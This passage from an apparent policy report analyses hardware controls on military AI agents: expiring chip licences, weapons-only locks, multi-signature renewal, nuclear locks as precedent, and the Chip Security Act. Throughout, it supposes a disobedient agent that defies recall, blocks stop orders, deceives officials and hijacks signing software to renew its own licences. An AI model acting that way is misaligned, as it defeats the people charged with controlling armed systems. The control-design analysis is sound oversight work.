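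Outages in the example are random. An enemy would make the choice harder, because one who learned that licences lasted three days would try to jam for four. Russian units lost good satellite links for months in 2026, and no useful licence could cover a gap that long. The navy could instead deliver licences by hand. If the boats visit a supply ship every four days, a sailor could bring the next licence on a memory stick, which jamming could not block.

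If the same ship supplied both the fuel and the licence, the licence would add little to the control the navy already has through fuel. A thirty-day licence would not restrain a boat with four days of fuel, and an attack drone that flies for 50 minutes has no time to renew one. Licences would add the most control over systems whose other inputs last a long time, such as a planner on the public grid or a long-endurance ship like the Defiant.

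FlexHEG's three-month firmware limit would be far too long to stop the agent in the strait. So would the one-month limit that Aarne and Petrie suggest for the period when engineers are still finding faults. Even a three-day licence would be long enough for the two more days of patrols the agent is seeking.

A short licence could change the agent's decision if its job takes longer than the licence lasts. In the earlier restraint example, the agent would obey rather than defy if a three-day licence reduced its chance of success from 80 percent to 10 percent after a cut-off. An agent that gains nothing from obeying would use whatever time it had left, and the expiry date might provoke it, as deadlines provoked GPT-5.2 in Payne's nuclear games.

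### Stop, carry on or go home

The navy must also decide what happens when permission does not arrive. The boats could fail closed and stop, fail open and carry on until ordered to stop, or lock only their weapons and sail home.

| Event | Fail closed | Fail open | Weapons lock only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy jams a loyal force | Boats drift | Boats keep fighting | Boats can sail but not fire |
| Agent ignores its recall | Stops when the licence expires | Continues if it blocks the stop order | Can sail but not fire after expiry |
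| Enemy steals the signing key | Enemy can keep chips running | Enemy can stop the whole force | Enemy can keep weapons unlocked |
| Signing office is destroyed | Force stops | Force continues | Force loses its weapons |

A disobedient agent could block the stop order, so a fail-open design suits only a system whose sudden loss would be worse than a period of disobedience. For example, a government might accept the risk of disobedience for interceptors that can hit only incoming missiles, but not for boats that can attack merchant ships.

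Locking only the weapons looks best for the boats in the strait. The navy would get its fleet back instead of leaving it adrift, and jamming would not sink anyone. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar fallback for data-centre chips, which would switch to restrictive basic rules when their permission expired. They think this would be very hard to build in early versions, because the chip would have to decide which calculations to allow. It is simpler on a boat, where the launcher and engine can have separate controls. But a boat with locked missiles could still ram a ship or frighten merchant captains away.

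### Splitting the decision

A single official who could disarm the country would be a tempting target for an enemy or coup plotters. Requiring several signatures spreads that power, but the number required determines who can stop the force.

If five officials must all sign each renewal of the chips' permission, any one of them can disable the force by refusing. If one signature is enough, the force stops only if all five refuse, and a disobedient agent needs to deceive only one. If the agent has a 5 percent chance of deceiving each official, independently of the others, it gets its renewal 23 percent of the time when one signature is enough, but about 0.1 percent of the time when three are required. Requiring three signatures also means the force stops only if three officials refuse, so no single general or minister can disable it.

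In Aarne and Petrie's basic plan, every approver must sign a change to the chip rules, but a majority can extend the existing ones, so no single government can coerce the others by threatening to block an extension. With only three approvers, however, two could use that threat against the third. Aarne and Petrie also worry that an approver might agree to stricter rules, then secretly extend the old ones for its own chips. A signing device that numbers every approval could prevent this. A ministry would need a similar safeguard to ensure that no officer secretly renewed a cancelled mission.

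Officials would not read every renewal. Forty boats that each renew every six hours need 160 renewals a day, or 58,400 a year, so the ministry would almost certainly let software sign them automatically. Permission would then continue until somebody intervened, and an agent that gained control of the signing software could keep renewing its own licences. Officials could instead sign one approval a week and let the software issue short licences under it, but the software would still need a way to receive an early cancellation.

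### The precedent of nuclear locks

The United States has used a similar control on nuclear weapons since the 1960s, called a permissive action link. This lock is built into the weapon and prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. By 1960 the United States had placed many nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe. Members of Congress who toured the bases that year found allied aircraft on alert with American nuclear bombs aboard, and in some places only one American sentry to stop anyone from taking off. They feared that an ally, a rogue officer or a thief might use one of the weapons. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons in NATO.

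The locks had to ensure that a nuclear weapon would always work when the president ordered it and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma, because most measures that help with one demand hurt the other. A longer code makes a stolen weapon harder to use, but also gives a tired crew more chances to make a mistake.

The armed forces cared more about "always", meaning that the weapons would always work when ordered. The US Navy kept the locks off its submarine missiles for decades, arguing that a submarine might be out of contact when it needed the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros into the 1970s, which the Air Force has denied. The disputed story still points to a real weakness: the people who must work with a lock every day can make it useless.

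Later versions lock after a few wrong guesses, and engineers build them so deep into the weapon that bypassing them means taking it apart. This is encouraging for chip licences because it shows that a military can accept such controls on the weapons it cares about most. But the comparison fails in several ways.

A bomb sits in storage for years and needs its code once, but a boat that renews its permission every six hours needs 1,460 permissions a year, and an enemy could try to block any of them. A bomb's lock that wrongly stays shut does no harm on an ordinary day, whereas a licence that wrongly expires could switch off an air-defence system that is in use. A planning model could also try to get itself unlocked, which a bomb can't do. The model runs all the time, has a lot of information about the force's networks, and can write convincing requests to the people who hold the codes.

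Nuclear locks are therefore a better model for controlling an agent's ammunition than for controlling its processors. The navy could put a coded lock on each missile and have a person unlock a few at a time. This would need no new AI chips, and a boat's missiles would stay locked even if the agent had replaced every processor on board. The locks would restrain only the armed part of the force, and a missile could not be recalled once fired.

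### Why soldiers and buyers would object

Officers who already worry about jamming will also worry that an enemy could capture the switch and disable their fleet. A navy with this concern should prefer expiring licences to a remote off-switch, because someone who steals the licensing key cannot stop chips that still receive genuine licences.

Hidden flaws remain a concern. Aarne and Petrie warn that a single firmware fault could let one state defeat the controls on very many devices at once. An enemy could also use such a fault to switch off devices on the first day of a war. Armies already accept similar risks in radios and encryption equipment, but a licence on every weapon would add another risk shared by all the weapons.

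The armed forces could ask for much longer licences in wartime. Longer licences would protect them from jamming, but would also weaken the state's control just when the state was giving the agent more weapons and more freedom to use them. A compromise would be to lengthen licences only for units under attack, after a human commander confirms the attack over a channel the agent does not control.

Foreign buyers have a different objection, which is that a supplier's government could interfere with their weapons. The White House's reported order to limit Ukraine's Starshield service showed how quickly this can happen to an ally. Technical standards also attract suspicion. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and they warn that flaws in a licensing system could let one bloc restrict another's chips in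 unexpected ways.

They suggest open designs, which every buyer's experts could inspect, or two control processors in one device, each made by a different bloc. The device would run only if both processors gave the same answer. They think the second processor might raise the cost of the controls from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's cost. It would stop either bloc from secretly allowing something forbidden. But either bloc could still stop the chip by making its processor give a wrong answer, so a buyer who mainly fears having its chips switched off would gain little.

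The better reply for a state's own forces is that the state can hold the key itself. A government buying American chips could insist on installing its own public key, so that only its own officials could issue licences. Its engineers would still have to trust that the manufacturer had not added a second key. Random testing could help, but it needs large samples. By Aarne and Petrie's figures, inspecting one device in a thousand would catch a batch of 1,000 altered devices 63 percent of the time. A batch of 40, enough for the boats in the strait, would go undetected 96 percent of the time.

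### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make American companies show that their advanced AI chips had not been smuggled to countries such as China, but it would not create licences. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), proposed on 28 June, would add a version of the Act to the House's annual defence bill. This version covers only advanced AI chips that are designed or marketed for data centres and that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. It excludes central processors, network switches and every chip inside the United States.

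The Commerce Department would have a year to require some form of check. Companies might allow on-site inspections, have a trusted firm certify that every chip was accounted for, or use signal delay to confirm a chip's location. Under an explicit provision, nothing in the text directs the department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The text also does not direct the department to require location checks that need hardware changes.

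Much of the argument has been about kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes Nvidia's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware", and replies that the bill explicitly forbids all three. On kill switches, at least, that claim goes further than the wording of Huizenga's version, which only avoids ordering the department to require them. Another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers, so the bill would neither create nor clearly prohibit a kill switch.

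The group has a stronger argument when it compares the bill with the Clipper chip, a US encryption device from the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to read messages. A location check would not read anything on the chip, and software could add it to existing hardware. Prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Facilities with no outside connection could use inspections instead. Industry groups have called the technology untested, but Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster that the tracking was feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America.

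The Act nearly passed in the first days of December 2026. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported in July that senators planned to put it in their defence bill with two other chip measures. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes China's objections that month. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's was still the one from its Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

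Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, publicly signalled support for the chip measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that this was the last approval the sponsors needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three measures in the annual defence bill. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures will probably become law if they stay in the bill.

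Even then, the Act would have almost no direct effect on a state's control over its own military agents. It would not cover a US Navy planning agent in Virginia or the processors on the Navy's boats. It would cover an ally's planning agent running on exported chips, but that agent could pass every location check by staying where it was. The Act would help to show where a chip is, but it would not give a navy a way to stop a disobedient fleet.

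The Chip Security Act might help indirectly if an agent copied itself to servers abroad. The June text allows, but does not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, which would give investigators a list of places to search. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that the record should be compulsory. It also calculates from an earlier committee text that stronger security measures might not be required until about four years after the bill passes. The June version keeps the same two-year periods, so if the bill were enacted this month, the measures might not be required until late 2030.

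The Act would also pay for studies of how to prevent unauthorised use of exported chips, and engineers might later apply the results to licences. But its treatment of kill switches suggests there is little support in Congress for requiring them in commercial chips. A navy that wants expiring permissions on its boats would have to require them in its contracts, and it could start with the missile launchers.
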